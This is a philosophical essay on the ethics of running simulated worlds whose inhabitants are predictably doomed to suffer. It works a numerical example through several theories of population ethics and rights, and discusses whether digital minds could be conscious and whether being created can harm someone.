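# Creating simulated populations whose suffering is predictable: consequentialist and rights-based reasoning

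## The decision to run a simulated world

A simulation is a system built to model another process, and most simulations raise no moral question about what goes on inside them. The philosopher David Chalmers remarks in *Reality+* that cosmologists who simulate the history of stars and galaxies don't need an ethics board's permission. But if the people in a simulated town have experiences, whoever starts the program brings conscious beings into existence. Someone who also knows how the program will go creates some of those beings knowing that they will suffer.

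Philosophers approach the decision to run a simulated world through population ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist), the ethics of having children, and the philosophy of rights, rather than through a separate theory. Broadly, consequentialists judge the decision by how well the simulated lives turn out, while rights theorists judge it by whether anyone inside the simulation would have a claim against the person who started it. The two approaches often lead to different answers.

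### From a health budget to a worked case

Anders Sandberg, who wrote about the ethics of simulations at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has an example of how ordinary policy research could raise this problem. Zeeya Merali's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* describes his example, in which a government with limited money for health care must choose between two policies. One produces better health overall but distributes care unequally, so a minority suffers horribly. The other gives everybody the same level of care, which may be quite low. Simulating both could help the government decide, and this is harmless as long as nothing in the simulation has experiences. If the simulated patients do feel something, the researchers may have caused a great deal of suffering while studying how to reduce it.

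Sandberg told Merali that sentience is less likely to arise by accident than by design, though he would not be surprised if accidental sentience were possible in principle. He thinks the most likely route is that people link together pieces of smart software that have no experiences on their own but acquire them once connected. A creator who knows what the program will contain is in a different position. That creator's choice also differs from a health minister's, because the minister's patients already exist and will be ill to some degree whatever she does, so doing nothing is just one more policy. The creator can prevent all of the illness by not running the program, since the people who would be ill would never exist.

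The creator is the person or body that decides whether to start a simulation, and an inhabitant is a conscious being who exists only inside it. In an invented case with fixed numbers, the creator has two programs ready and can run at most one.

| | Inhabitants | Good in each life | Suffering in each life | Net for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, the fortunate | 950 | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| World A, the unfortunate | 50 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
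| World B, everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | +8 |

World B has a kinder policy than World A, but its thousand inhabitants are different individuals from the thousand in World A. The third option is to run neither world, in which case none of the two thousand ever exists.

Nobody can measure welfare this finely. The table gives exact figures anyway so that two people who disagree about World A have the same facts and must be disagreeing about morality. A unit stands for the same amount of good or bad in every life. The table covers only the inhabitants, so the basic case leaves out any benefit to others, such as real patients saved because of what a health ministry learned from the run.

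Every inhabitant of both worlds suffers. The fortunate 950 in World A suffer more than anyone in World B (5 units against 2), but they end up much better off overall, and their lives are good for them. The other 50 have nothing good to offset their 100 units of suffering. Their lives are not worth living, meaning only that the bad outweighs the good for the inhabitant living that life. This is not a judgement about how much these inhabitants matter.

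These two objections rule out different things, though they are easy to confuse because both worlds would contain suffering. Merali mentions the view that nobody should make a universe if there is any chance it will contain a sentient being who suffers pain. That view excludes World B as firmly as World A, and it is hard to see how it could permit ordinary human parenthood. An objection to creating lives not worth living does not apply to World B, or to a version of World A with only the 950 good lives. So a person who finds World A intolerable still has to work out why. If the reason is the 5 units of suffering in each good life, they need to explain why 25 units of good do not make up for them. If the reason is the 50 lives not worth living, they have not yet objected to simulated suffering as such.

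### Determinism, welfare and moral status

A simulation is deterministic if its starting state and rules fix everything that happens in it. Running it again from the same start produces the same lives, including the same suffering. A program can use random-looking numbers and still be deterministic if a formula generates them from a starting number the creator chose. Inhabitants still feel their pain even when the starting state and rules determine it.

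Determinism does not by itself give anyone knowledge. The 50 bad lives may follow from World A's starting state much as the thousandth decimal of the square root of two follows from what a square root is, and a creator could be ignorant of both until somebody did the calculation. The worked case therefore adds knowledge as a separate assumption: the creator has the table before starting anything. (How the creator could have got it without running the program is a real difficulty.)

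The net figures in the table are lifetime welfare, which is all the good in a life minus all the bad, for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as good. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, counted only pleasure. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues for a longer list that includes getting what one wants. He imagines two people with exactly the same experiences. Both want a monogamous partner and believe they have one, but only one of them is right. Chalmers thinks one life can be better than the other even though the two people feel the same things.

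He adds an example that comes closer to simulated lives. If a script had guaranteed his success as a philosopher, regardless of the quality of his books, his life would have been much less good than he had thought, even if he never found out. The comparison with an inhabitant of a deterministic program is inexact, because her success can still come about through her own work, whereas the script would have delivered his sales whatever his books were like. The figures in the worked case already include any deduction for this kind of loss, so they hold whichever account of the good turns out to be correct.

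In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers adopts the definition that a being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view, cups have no moral status, dogs have some, and humans have full moral status. Philosophers disagree about which capacity confers it. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* inspired the modern animal-rights movement, thinks it is the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things. Chalmers thinks that consciousness of any sort is probably enough. His test case is the "philosophical Vulcan", a conscious being who perceives, thinks and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain. He considers it monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel. The inhabitants of both worlds are conscious and also suffer, so they have moral status on either account.

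The inhabitants of Worlds A and B have full moral status, though someone could grant all that and still rank them below ordinary humans because they live in a computer. In *Reality+*, Chalmers responds by asking whether, if we were simulated, our simulators could acceptably kill five of us to save one of their own. He thinks not, and he thinks the same applies to how we treat conscious people in our own simulations. This is an appeal to intuition more than a proof, and a determined opponent could accept that the killing would be permissible. But the opponent would then have to explain why location matters when the experiences are alike, and there seems to be no good reason why it would.

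### Two families of theory

A welfare-focused theory is a consequentialist theory that ranks acts by the welfare in their outcomes. To apply one, the creator needs both the table and a rule for combining its entries. Adherents disagree about the rule, so there is no single consequentialist answer about World A until someone specifies which rule to use. Merali mentions people who subtract the unhappy from the happy and go ahead if the result is positive, and others who look at average happiness. Some theorists give extra weight to whoever is worst off.

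On a rights-focused theory, individuals hold claims that a better total does not by itself override. The usual illustration is the transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save several others. Killing the patient would save more lives, but a defender of rights answers that the patient has a claim against being killed, which other people's need does not cancel. Many rights theorists allow something else to lift a claim, such as the holder's consent or a looming catastrophe. They also disagree about who can hold claims. It is hard to see how an inhabitant who will exist only if the creator presses the button could have a claim that the creator not press it. A rights theorist who thinks such claims impossible may have surprisingly few grounds for objecting to World A.

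A consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes, but she need not count only welfare. She can also count rights violations among the bad things in an outcome. If each of the 50 inhabitants is wronged by being created, she will count 50 wrongs against World A in addition to her assessment of its welfare. She still differs from a rights theorist in that she will commit one violation to prevent five others like it, because five are worse than one. On a rights-focused theory, the one person's claim is still a barrier to committing that violation.

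Other consequentialists apply the test to general rules instead of single acts. Chalmers notes that a rule against killing healthy patients may have the best results overall because hospitals work better under it, even though more people die in some cases when it is followed. He then considers a rule that permits killing when it saves more people and nobody will ever know. This still seems immoral to him, even if adopting the rule would have better consequences. A sealed simulation is rather like the case this second rule covers. The hospital rule is beneficial largely because it preserves other patients' trust, but there need not be anyone in a similar position watching World A. A consequentialist who wants a general rule to protect the 50 would have to show that the rule has other benefits.

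Moral philosophy includes approaches outside these two families. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe attacked both and proposed that people ask whether an act is unjust, brave, or kind instead of whether it is morally right. Sandberg told Merali that philosophers have reached no consensus on simulated worlds and that someone comes up with a counterexample to every argument.

### Could the inhabitants be conscious?

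If simulated people feel nothing, the 100 units of suffering are numbers in a file, and the creator could run World A as freely as a weather model. The worked case assumes that they do feel. Whether any computer program could feel is still disputed, and Chalmers and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith have debated the question directly.

In Chalmers's main argument, a person who is certainly conscious has her neurons replaced one by one with chips until no neurons remain. Each chip takes in and sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so the pattern of activity stays the same. She behaves as before and still says that the coffee smells good. If chips cannot support experience, hers must have vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually, without her noticing. Chalmers finds neither believable. He concludes that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one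 another, not on what they are made of, and that a good enough simulation of a brain would also be conscious. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he puts the probability that conscious humanlike simulations are possible at more than 50%, but admits that he could be wrong "because nobody understands consciousness".

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, disputes the premise that nothing changes as parts of a brain are replaced. A replacement part will fire a fraction of a millisecond early or late, and because timing matters in brains, the person's behaviour will shift too, at first only in details such as a slightly different hand movement. If both brain activity and behaviour differ, there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same, and it may change a little at first and then a lot.

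Godfrey-Smith also suspects that experience depends on both the spikes that pass from neuron to neuron and slower electrical oscillations, which the chips would lack. These oscillations spread across large regions of the brain as ions move through cell membranes, and they affect which neurons fire when. A computer can represent the oscillations by rapidly writing values to memory addresses, but he denies that this amounts to having them. The system would need a version of the process itself, carried out in a different material but with the right relations between its parts.

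In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that his argument does not require a perfect copy of the brain. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, so a simulation accurate to within that noise would still behave like a human being. As for the oscillations, he argues that the parts of a running computer act on one another, so at some level of abstraction the computer has the brain's dynamics and does not merely describe them.

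Chalmers seems to be right on the first point. His argument can still hold if the person's behaviour changes slightly, as long as she does not start reporting that her experiences are fading, and experiments may one day test whether she would. Their main disagreement is over the second point. Both men accept that a computer could reproduce the brain's dynamics at some level of description, but they disagree about whether consciousness depends on that level. Neither has an argument that settles the question, and Chalmers allows that biological views are serious possibilities.

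In a later reply, *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith gives his own estimate of a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations, in a broad sense, are possible. This is not an estimate of the chance that such a simulation exists, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that anybody will ever make them in huge numbers.

Even 10% is a lot for a creator deciding whether to run World A, since running it could create 50 lives of unrelieved suffering. The philosopher Bradford Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, is more confident than Godfrey-Smith. He estimates a roughly 60% chance that large-scale conscious simulations (tens of thousands of minds or more) will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do become feasible, he estimates about a 60% chance that people will run thousands of them intentionally and about a 40% chance that people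 will run thousands without believing the simulations are conscious. Both could happen.

Nobody has shown that any existing simulation has conscious inhabitants. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys brain models that reproduce specific behaviours of a worm and known circuit dynamics in a fruit fly, but it leaves aside the question of consciousness. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. Researchers have also used language models as characters in small simulated societies, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports evidence, though not decisive evidence, against consciousness in the language models of 2024.

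## How welfare-focused theories score the population

If the inhabitants would be conscious, a consequentialist still has to choose a rule for combining their lives into a score for the whole population. Philosophers call such a rule a population axiology, and it usually depends only on each inhabitant's lifetime welfare.

### The total view

The simplest rule is to add. Writing u for one person's lifetime welfare, the total view is:

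Value = the sum of u over everyone who ever lives

World A adds (950 × 20) − (50 × 100) = 14,000. World B adds 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, and running neither adds nothing, so World A is best. One life at −100 cancels out five lives at +20. The creator could replace fortunate inhabitants of World A with tormented ones until 99 of the thousand were in torment, and it would still score higher than World B. With 166 in torment, it would still score higher than running neither.

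The best-known objection to adding up welfare comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Greaves's *Population axiology*, the total view implies that for any outcome, however good, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In the units of the worked case, a thousand superb lives at +100 total 100,000, and a program with slightly more than a million inhabitants at +0.1 has a higher total. Those million lives might be dull throughout, with potatoes to eat and Muzak to listen to, or they might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh the agony.

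The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, describes a harsher version that is closer to World A, the "very repugnant conclusion". In this version, the better outcome also contains any number of terrible lives, provided there are enough barely good ones to outweigh them. A program with a thousand lives at −100 and slightly more than two million at +0.1 would outscore the thousand superb lives.

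Some philosophers think this implication doesn't rule out the total view. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a statement with 29 signatories, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition, because people cannot picture very large numbers, are bad at compounding small ones, and may imagine a bad life when they try to imagine one barely worth living. Parfit himself eventually decided he had been wrong to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

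These explanations do little to account for people's reaction to World A, though. It has only a thousand inhabitants, the good lives in it are clearly good, and people are bothered by the 100 units of unrelieved suffering in each of 50 lives. A defender of the total view can't attribute that reaction to trouble with large numbers, and has to say that the 950 good lives outweigh the suffering.

### The average view

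The average view divides the total by the number of people:

Value = the sum of u ÷ the number of people who ever live

On their own, World A averages 14 and World B averages 8. But the rule covers everyone, including outsiders (people outside the simulation who exist whatever the creator decides). Suppose there are 10,000 outsiders.

| Average welfare of the outsiders | Run neither | Run World A | Run World B |
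|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.00 | 28.55 | 28.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 9.82 |

If the outsiders average 30, both programs lower the average and the creator should run neither. If they average 10, World A raises the average and World B still lowers it. The programs themselves are the same in both rows. Since the average includes everyone who ever lives, the right decision could depend on how well life went for people who died before computers existed.

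It's also hard to see how World B could make anything worse, since its inhabitants have lives worth living and take nothing from anyone. Greaves notes that many philosophers are willing to accept that adding such people can be bad. But few can accept the implication that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones, which Arrhenius (2000) named the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. In the worked case, with the outsiders at 30, running World B lowers the average to 28. Running a program containing only the unfortunate 50 from World A would lower it to 29.35, because there are so few of them. So on the average view, creating 50 people in torment is better than creating a thousand people with modestly good lives.

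In a related case that Parfit called Hell Three, nearly everyone alive is in agony, and any children they have will suffer slightly less than their parents. The children would raise the average, so on the average view people ought to have them.

Supporters might accept some of this if averaging at least avoided the repugnant conclusion. But Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that many rules thought to avoid it fail to when there is a population that the choice does not affect. For example, if the 10,000 outsiders average −10, adding a hundred superb lives at +100 raises the overall average to about −8.9, while adding a million lives at +0.1 raises it to zero. The average view therefore favors the million lives, though they are barely worth living. It seems a poor guide for the creator, even though its concern for quality has some merit.

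### A critical level

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a modified form of addition. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level c:

Value = the sum of (u − c) over everyone who ever lives

World A scores 14,000 − 1,000c, so it is worth running if c is below 14. World B scores 8,000 − 1,000c, so it is worth running if c is below 8. When c is above zero, a life just below it can still be good for the person living it. If c is 10, an inhabitant of World B still has a good life, but the rule implies that her existence makes the world worse. Critics find this hard to explain if she is glad to be alive and harms nobody.

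A critical level doesn't protect the unfortunate 50 in World A, because it takes the same amount off every life. Both worlds have a thousand inhabitants, so World A stays 6,000 units ahead at every value of c. As c rises, World B stops being worth running before World A does, even though World B contains no bad lives.

Raising c above 14 rules out World A, but in the worked case every critical level that high also leads to the sadistic conclusion. At c = 15, World B scores −7,000, which is worse than the 50 bad lives on their own, at 50 × (−100 − 15) = −5,750. A low critical level does little to avoid the repugnant conclusion. At c = 1, a vast population at welfare level 1.1 can still outrank any number of superb lives. Greaves presents this as a dilemma for anyone who defends a critical level.

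### Giving suffering extra weight

The trouble with World A may be that the total view lets one unit of good cancel one unit of suffering. A consequentialist can change this by multiplying suffering by some number k greater than 1, but must then decide exactly what k multiplies.

One method adds up the good and bad in each life first, then applies k only to lives whose total is negative. World A scores 19,000 − 5,000k, and World B stays at 8,000 because it has no negative lives. World A is better than running no simulation if k is below 3.8, and better than World B if k is below 2.2.

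The other method applies k to every episode of suffering, whoever has it. World A contains 950 × 25 = 23,750 units of good and 9,750 units of suffering (4,750 in the fortunate lives and 5,000 in the unfortunate ones), so it scores 23,750 − 9,750k. World B scores 10,000 − 2,000k. World A is now better than running nothing only if k is below about 2.44, and better than World B only if k is below about 1.77. World B is worse than running nothing if k is above 5.

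| Weight k | A, by lifetime | B, by lifetime | A, by episode | B, by episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 4,250 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | −5,500 | 4,000 |
| 4 | −1,000 | 8,000 | −15,250 | 2,000 |

The methods give different results because nearly half of World A's suffering happens to people whose lives are good. Lifetime scoring subtracts each fortunate inhabitant's 5 units of suffering from her 25 units of good before applying the weight, while episode scoring multiplies those 5 units by the weight too. At k = 2, this difference changes which world is best.

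There is a decent argument for each. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that netting out hides "rollercoaster lives", which contain unbearable suffering along with enough bliss to balance it. If each fortunate inhabitant had 1,020 units of good and 1,000 of suffering, her net would still be +20 and World A's lifetime score would not change, which does look like an omission. On the other hand, the table's units already reflect how bad suffering is for the person who has it. If 25 units of good outweigh 5 units of suffering for her, giving her suffering extra weight misrepresents that balance. At k = 6 the creator would have to count her life as a loss, although it is well worth living.

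Lifetime scoring seems better for a creator who is worried about the 50, because unlike the fortunate inhabitants, they have nothing in their own lives that makes up for their suffering. Someone who thinks that no bliss makes up for agony, even when the same person experiences both, should score episodes instead or dispute the table's figures for lives that contain both.

### The procreation asymmetry as a claim about value

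Many people would go further and deny that good lives count in favour of creating anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Few people are neutral about making miserable ones. The combination is the procreation asymmetry, and its usual form concerns reasons: an expected bad life is a strong reason against creating it, while an expected good life is little or no reason in favour. (David Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain is a separate claim, about whether existence harms those who come into it.)

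When used to score new lives, the asymmetry gives a bad life its full negative value and a good life zero. World A scores −5,000, which makes it worse than running nothing. World B scores zero, so the creator has no welfare-based reason either to run it or not to run it. These results are close to many people's intuitions about the two worlds.

However, Greaves describes an argument by John Broome that challenges the score of zero. Applied to World B, the argument starts with a creator who could give the same thousand inhabitants either 8 units each or 80. If each version is exactly as good as running nothing, the two versions must be equally good. But the version at 80 is better for every inhabitant and worse for no one, so "neutral" can't mean "equally good".

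One repair is to treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. As a general rule this goes much too far, because it implies that a future in which everyone lives in bliss is no better than one in which different people live in hell. A defender of the asymmetry needs a more limited kind of incomparability and has to explain when it applies.

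Large populations raise a further difficulty. If good lives never count in favour of creating a population, running a program with a million superb lives and one life at −100 is worse than running nothing. By the same reasoning, creating a new human generation would be worse than creating none, since any large generation will include some people whose lives are dreadful.

McMahan named the asymmetry in earlier work, but in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (2024) he defends only a weaker form. He thinks there is a reason to create someone who would have a good life, but that it is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. Unlike withholding a benefit from an existing person, not creating someone leaves nobody worse off. The reason against creating misery is weakened little or not at all, because suffering is just as bad when its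 victim would otherwise never have existed.

McMahan doesn't propose a number for the discount, but the worked case gives a threshold. If the creator uses lifetime totals, World A is better than nothing as long as a unit of net benefit counts for more than about 26% of a unit of net harm (the reciprocal of the 3.8 weight). People who accept McMahan's view can therefore disagree about World A, while the strict asymmetry rules it out however small the bad part gets.

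His view can also imply that creating a few people who suffer is better than creating many whose lives are worth living. He thinks the benefits within a life must be substantially greater than the harms to justify creating it. Suppose the weight on harms is 2. A life with 10 units of good and 6 of suffering is worth living, at +4, but scores −2. Creating 5,001 people with such lives would then be slightly worse than creating the unfortunate 50, whose suffering scores −10,000. McMahan grants that his view may imply a sadistic conclusion of this kind, though he thinks there are arguments that it does not. Applying the weight to lifetime totals instead avoids the problem, since a life worth living never gets a negative score.

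### Negative utilitarianism

Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so World A scores −9,750, World B scores −2,000 and running nothing scores zero. On this view, the creator should run neither world, but if she had to choose one, it should be World B.

Unlike the asymmetry, this theory counts the 2 units of suffering even in a life that also contains 10 units of good. It also has implications beyond creation. R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that a duty to minimise suffering would require anyone who could painlessly end all sentient life to do so, without asking. Most philosophers have taken this as a refutation of the theory.

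Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to save the theory by changing what it counts. He recognises two fundamental needs, one not to suffer and one to direct one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. He then replaces straightforward minimising with questions about whether something frustrates a being's fundamental needs, whether the being has accepted it and, if not, whether the being can deal with it unaided. If the being can't, others have a provisional duty to help, which stands unless helping would frustrate somebody else's fundamental needs. In a conflict the theory gives no final answer, and people must consult logic, common sense and other moral considerations.

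This blocks the duty to destroy. Häyry thinks that if humanity chooses to carry on, nobody may press a button that makes it vanish, even though its suffering will continue. He gives other animals some of the same protection because they generally act as if they want to survive.

It doesn't help the creator much, because the veto belongs to beings who already exist, and no inhabitant exists before the program starts. Häyry's discussion of parenthood is the nearest parallel. People who want children have a claim based on their autonomy, but meeting it brings a new being's pain and frustration into the world, and he calls such a claim "bold". In his view, parents have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce, pending further argument. A creator would presumably have at least as strong a duty not to run a simulation, and that duty would cover World B too.

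Häyry only briefly defends leaving happiness out. He says he has simply posited this starting point, but adds in a note that putting some people's happiness ahead of other people's suffering seems callous to him. Many critics of World A would agree. But the remark doesn't apply to World B, where the same person has both the 2 units of suffering and the 10 units of good. An argument against World B would have to show that a person's own happiness can't make up for her own suffering, which is much harder to believe.

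### Why every rule has a bad case

Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a formula that behaves like the total view when populations are small and like the average view when they are large. Arrhenius shows that it can still rank adding a person with negative welfare above adding two people with positive welfare. Suppose the population is one person with a welfare of 100. With one choice of Ng's constant, adding two people at +1 gives the population a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives it about 94.

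Theodore Sider constructed another formula to show that a rule could avoid the repugnant conclusion without treating extra good lives as bad. It ranks the good lives from best to worst and the bad lives from worst to best, then gives each successive life in either list a smaller weight. If each weight is 99% of the one before and there are no outsiders, World A scores about −1,950 and World B about +800. World A's critics want that ranking, but the formula produces it for a bad reason. Good lives after the first few hundred add little to the score, while the 50 bad lives are few enough to keep most of their weight. If there were already a thousand tormented lives, adding another would lower the score by almost nothing. The rule can also lower the score when welfare moves from someone very well off to someone worse off, and Sider never recommended it.

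Proofs by Arrhenius and others help explain this pattern. They show that, for several lists of plausible conditions, no theory can satisfy every condition on the list. Such conditions include avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions and not favouring inequality for its own sake. *The very repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2003) proves a similar result for a list that includes avoiding the very repugnant conclusion. One way out is to accept the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives, which is partly why the total view still has defenders.

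Greaves thinks rights theorists are wrong to treat the theorems as a problem only for other theories, as they sometimes do. Any plausible moral theory needs some account of which outcomes are better, even if it also limits what people may do to bring them about. Arrhenius has also proved versions of the theorems that are about what one ought to choose and don't use the idea of a better outcome.

### Patients outside, and very large numbers inside

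The basic case leaves out why a health ministry would want the simulation. Suppose running either world would teach the ministry something that improves the lives of existing patients. Each rule then has a threshold, the benefit to people outside the simulation at which running the program is as good as not running it.

| Rule | Price for World A | Price for World B |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | none | none |
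| Average view, outsiders at 30 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Critical level of 15 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Weight of 4 on negative lifetimes | 1,000 | none |
| Asymmetry as a scoring rule | 5,000 | none |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | 9,750 of suffering prevented | 2,000 of suffering prevented |

(The table assumes that the patients have lives worth living either way. The average view's prices are the same however many outsiders there are.)

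If 50 million patients in a national health service each gained a thousandth of a unit, the total benefit would be 50,000 units, more than any figure in the table. A strict negative utilitarian would count the gain only insofar as it reduced pain. But a consequentialist who rejects World A as a private project may have to accept it as medical research. The benefit gives her no reason to run World A, however, if she can get the same knowledge another way, such as from a model with no conscious patients.

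The simulated population could also be enormous. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people could copy digital minds quickly and cheaply, so a digital population could grow as fast as the available hardware. A creator might run a million programs like World A, each with different inhabitants. (Whether repeated runs of the same program add anything is a separate question.) The total view would count this as a gain of 14 billion units, even though it would include 50 million lives of unrelieved suffering.

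The number of lives matters even to a creator who is unsure which theory is right. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, by Greaves and Ord, considers someone who multiplies the value each theory assigns to an outcome by her confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. It shows that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the choices that are best under the total and critical-level views, even if she has little confidence in either. The total view comes to outweigh the average view, for example, because the loss in the average is limited while the total keeps rising. With outsiders at 30, no number of World A programs can pull the average below 14.

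Under both the total view and the asymmetry, the size of the score can grow without limit as programs are added, so a large enough simulation is not always worth running. Suppose the creator has 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in the asymmetry, and treats their units as equivalent. Each program is then worth 1,400 − 4,500 = −3,100 to her, and a million programs are a million times worse. Because digital lives are easy to create in large numbers, a mistake about which rule is correct can have larger consequences in either direction.

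### The separateness of persons

An objection that John Rawls made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) could be raised against all of these calculations. It makes sense for one person to accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because she will be there to enjoy it. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as though its members were one person, and so fail to take the differences between people seriously.

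The complaint fits World A well. No one receives the 14,000 units. Instead, 950 people each have a net 20 units of welfare, and 50 people have nothing but suffering, for which the others' happiness does not compensate them. In World B, everyone has more good than bad in their own life. An objection to adding welfare across people therefore distinguishes the two worlds, while an objection to all simulated suffering counts against both.

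A consequentialist can reply that her claim that World A is a better outcome than nothing doesn't imply that the 50 are compensated. She reaches it by counting every inhabitant separately and giving each one's suffering its full weight. She can add that everyone makes trade-offs between people. A health minister who funds one treatment instead of another makes some patients worse off so that more patients, or sicker ones, can be better off. A few philosophers, such as John Taurek, deny that it is better to save many people than to save one, but most would rather add up welfare across people than accept that view.

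This is a good reply to the charge that adding is a confusion, but it doesn't show that five good lives outweigh one life of torment. A consequentialist moved by Rawls's complaint can give negative lives more weight, but any finite weight only changes the number of good lives needed. At k = 10, slightly more than 2,500 fortunate inhabitants would outweigh the 50. A critic who thinks no number would be enough can say that the outcome is always worse, but then she must say the same about every large human generation. Or she can say that the creator may not do this to the 50 even if the outcome is better.

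## Whether being created can harm the one created

Someone who says that the creator may not do this to the unfortunate 50, even for a better outcome, assumes that starting World A does something to them, and most naturally that it harms them. But on the most familiar account of harm, it isn't clear that starting World A can harm them.

### The comparative account

On the comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms him because he would have got home uninjured if the driver had braked. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg does not harm the patient overall, because the patient would have died without the operation. To apply the account, we need two welfare levels for the same person, the one she has and the one she would have had.

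One of the 50, whom we can call Ruth, has a welfare level of −100, but she has no other level to compare it with. If the creator had left the program off, Ruth would not have existed, so she would have had no welfare level at all, whereas somebody in a dreamless coma might have a level of zero. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta on this point. He says that the zero on a welfare scale does not come from a comparison with non-existence, because the unborn are not a class of people who have some level of wellbeing.

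John Broome has turned this gap into an argument that existence can never be better for someone than non-existence. It also works with "better" and "worse" exchanged, which is the version that matters for Ruth:

1. Suppose that existing is worse for Ruth than never existing.
2. Then, if she had never existed, that would have been better for her.
3. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ruth for anything to be better for.
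4. So existing cannot be worse for her than never existing.

If the argument works, creating World A neither harms nor benefits any of its inhabitants in the comparative sense. Derek Parfit accepted most of this but thought that causing someone to exist can still be good for her, even though it isn't better for her than never existing.

### Comparing a life with no life

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the move from step 1 to step 2. They treat "worse for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs. States of affairs are abstract, so they can exist without being actual, much as a plan exists even if nobody carries it out, but a person is concrete and exists only if she lives. So if Ruth exists, all three things exist, and her life can be worse for her than never existing. If she had never existed, the relation could not have held, because there would have been no Ruth for it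 to relate to the two states of affairs.

If her life is worse for her than non-existence, then non-existence is better for her than her life, since both claims state the same comparison. It doesn't follow that non-existence *would have been* better for her if she had never existed. Broome needs a further principle to reach that conclusion, namely that a comparison between two outcomes must hold whichever of them comes about. Krister Bykvist has proposed such a principle, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see no good reason to apply it to outcomes in which the person doesn't exist.

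This removes an obstacle but doesn't explain what makes Ruth's life worse for her than no life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012), in *Better to be than not to be?*, use the fitting-attitudes analysis of value to explain this. Roughly, one state is better for a person than another if anyone who cares about her ought to prefer it for her sake. A friend of Ruth's could reasonably wish, for her sake, that she had never existed, without having a view about how she would have fared if she hadn't.

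The comparison is true only if the creator runs the program, because otherwise there is nobody for whom never existing was better. She can still use it when deciding whether to go ahead. She knows that if she runs World A, there will be 50 people for whom existing is worse than never existing, and she can treat that as a reason not to run it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, go further, arguing that never existing can itself be worse for a potential person who would have had a good life. One way to make sense of this is to treat people as abstract objects, such as collections of properties that exist whether or not anyone has them. This idea has some appeal for a deterministic simulation, because the program file fixes everything about Ruth before anyone runs it. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that abstract objects have no bodies, make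 no decisions and cannot be happy or sad. A file that describes Ruth's pain is not in pain, and it does not benefit from being left unrun.

In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) consider a more general metaphysical argument, which starts from the premise that merely possible people do not exist. They think the argument proves too much, because it would imply that no world is better than any other for any person, and we could not then say that treatment is better for a patient than neglect. They also suggest that "better for her" may not express a relation between a person and two outcomes. If it doesn't, Ruth's absence from one of the outcomes need not prevent the comparison.

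Accepting such comparisons has some strange results. 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* raises the question of whether the First World War was better for people who would not exist without it. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, it may have been, even though the war was terrible for the world. This doesn't imply that anybody should be glad about the war all things considered, though it sounds callous.

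Denying that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing is much harder to defend for anyone who also thinks that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Someone who holds both views must say that a future of bliss is no better than a future in which different people live in hell, because neither is better for anyone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this verdict is clearly wrong. Most philosophers avoid it by denying that a better outcome must be better for somebody.

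Broome's argument therefore does not show that World A leaves the 50 unharmed. Still, if Ruth's friend ought to wish that Ruth had never existed, that is surely because Ruth's life is so bad. A simpler account of harm would be based directly on how bad the life is.

### Harm without a comparison

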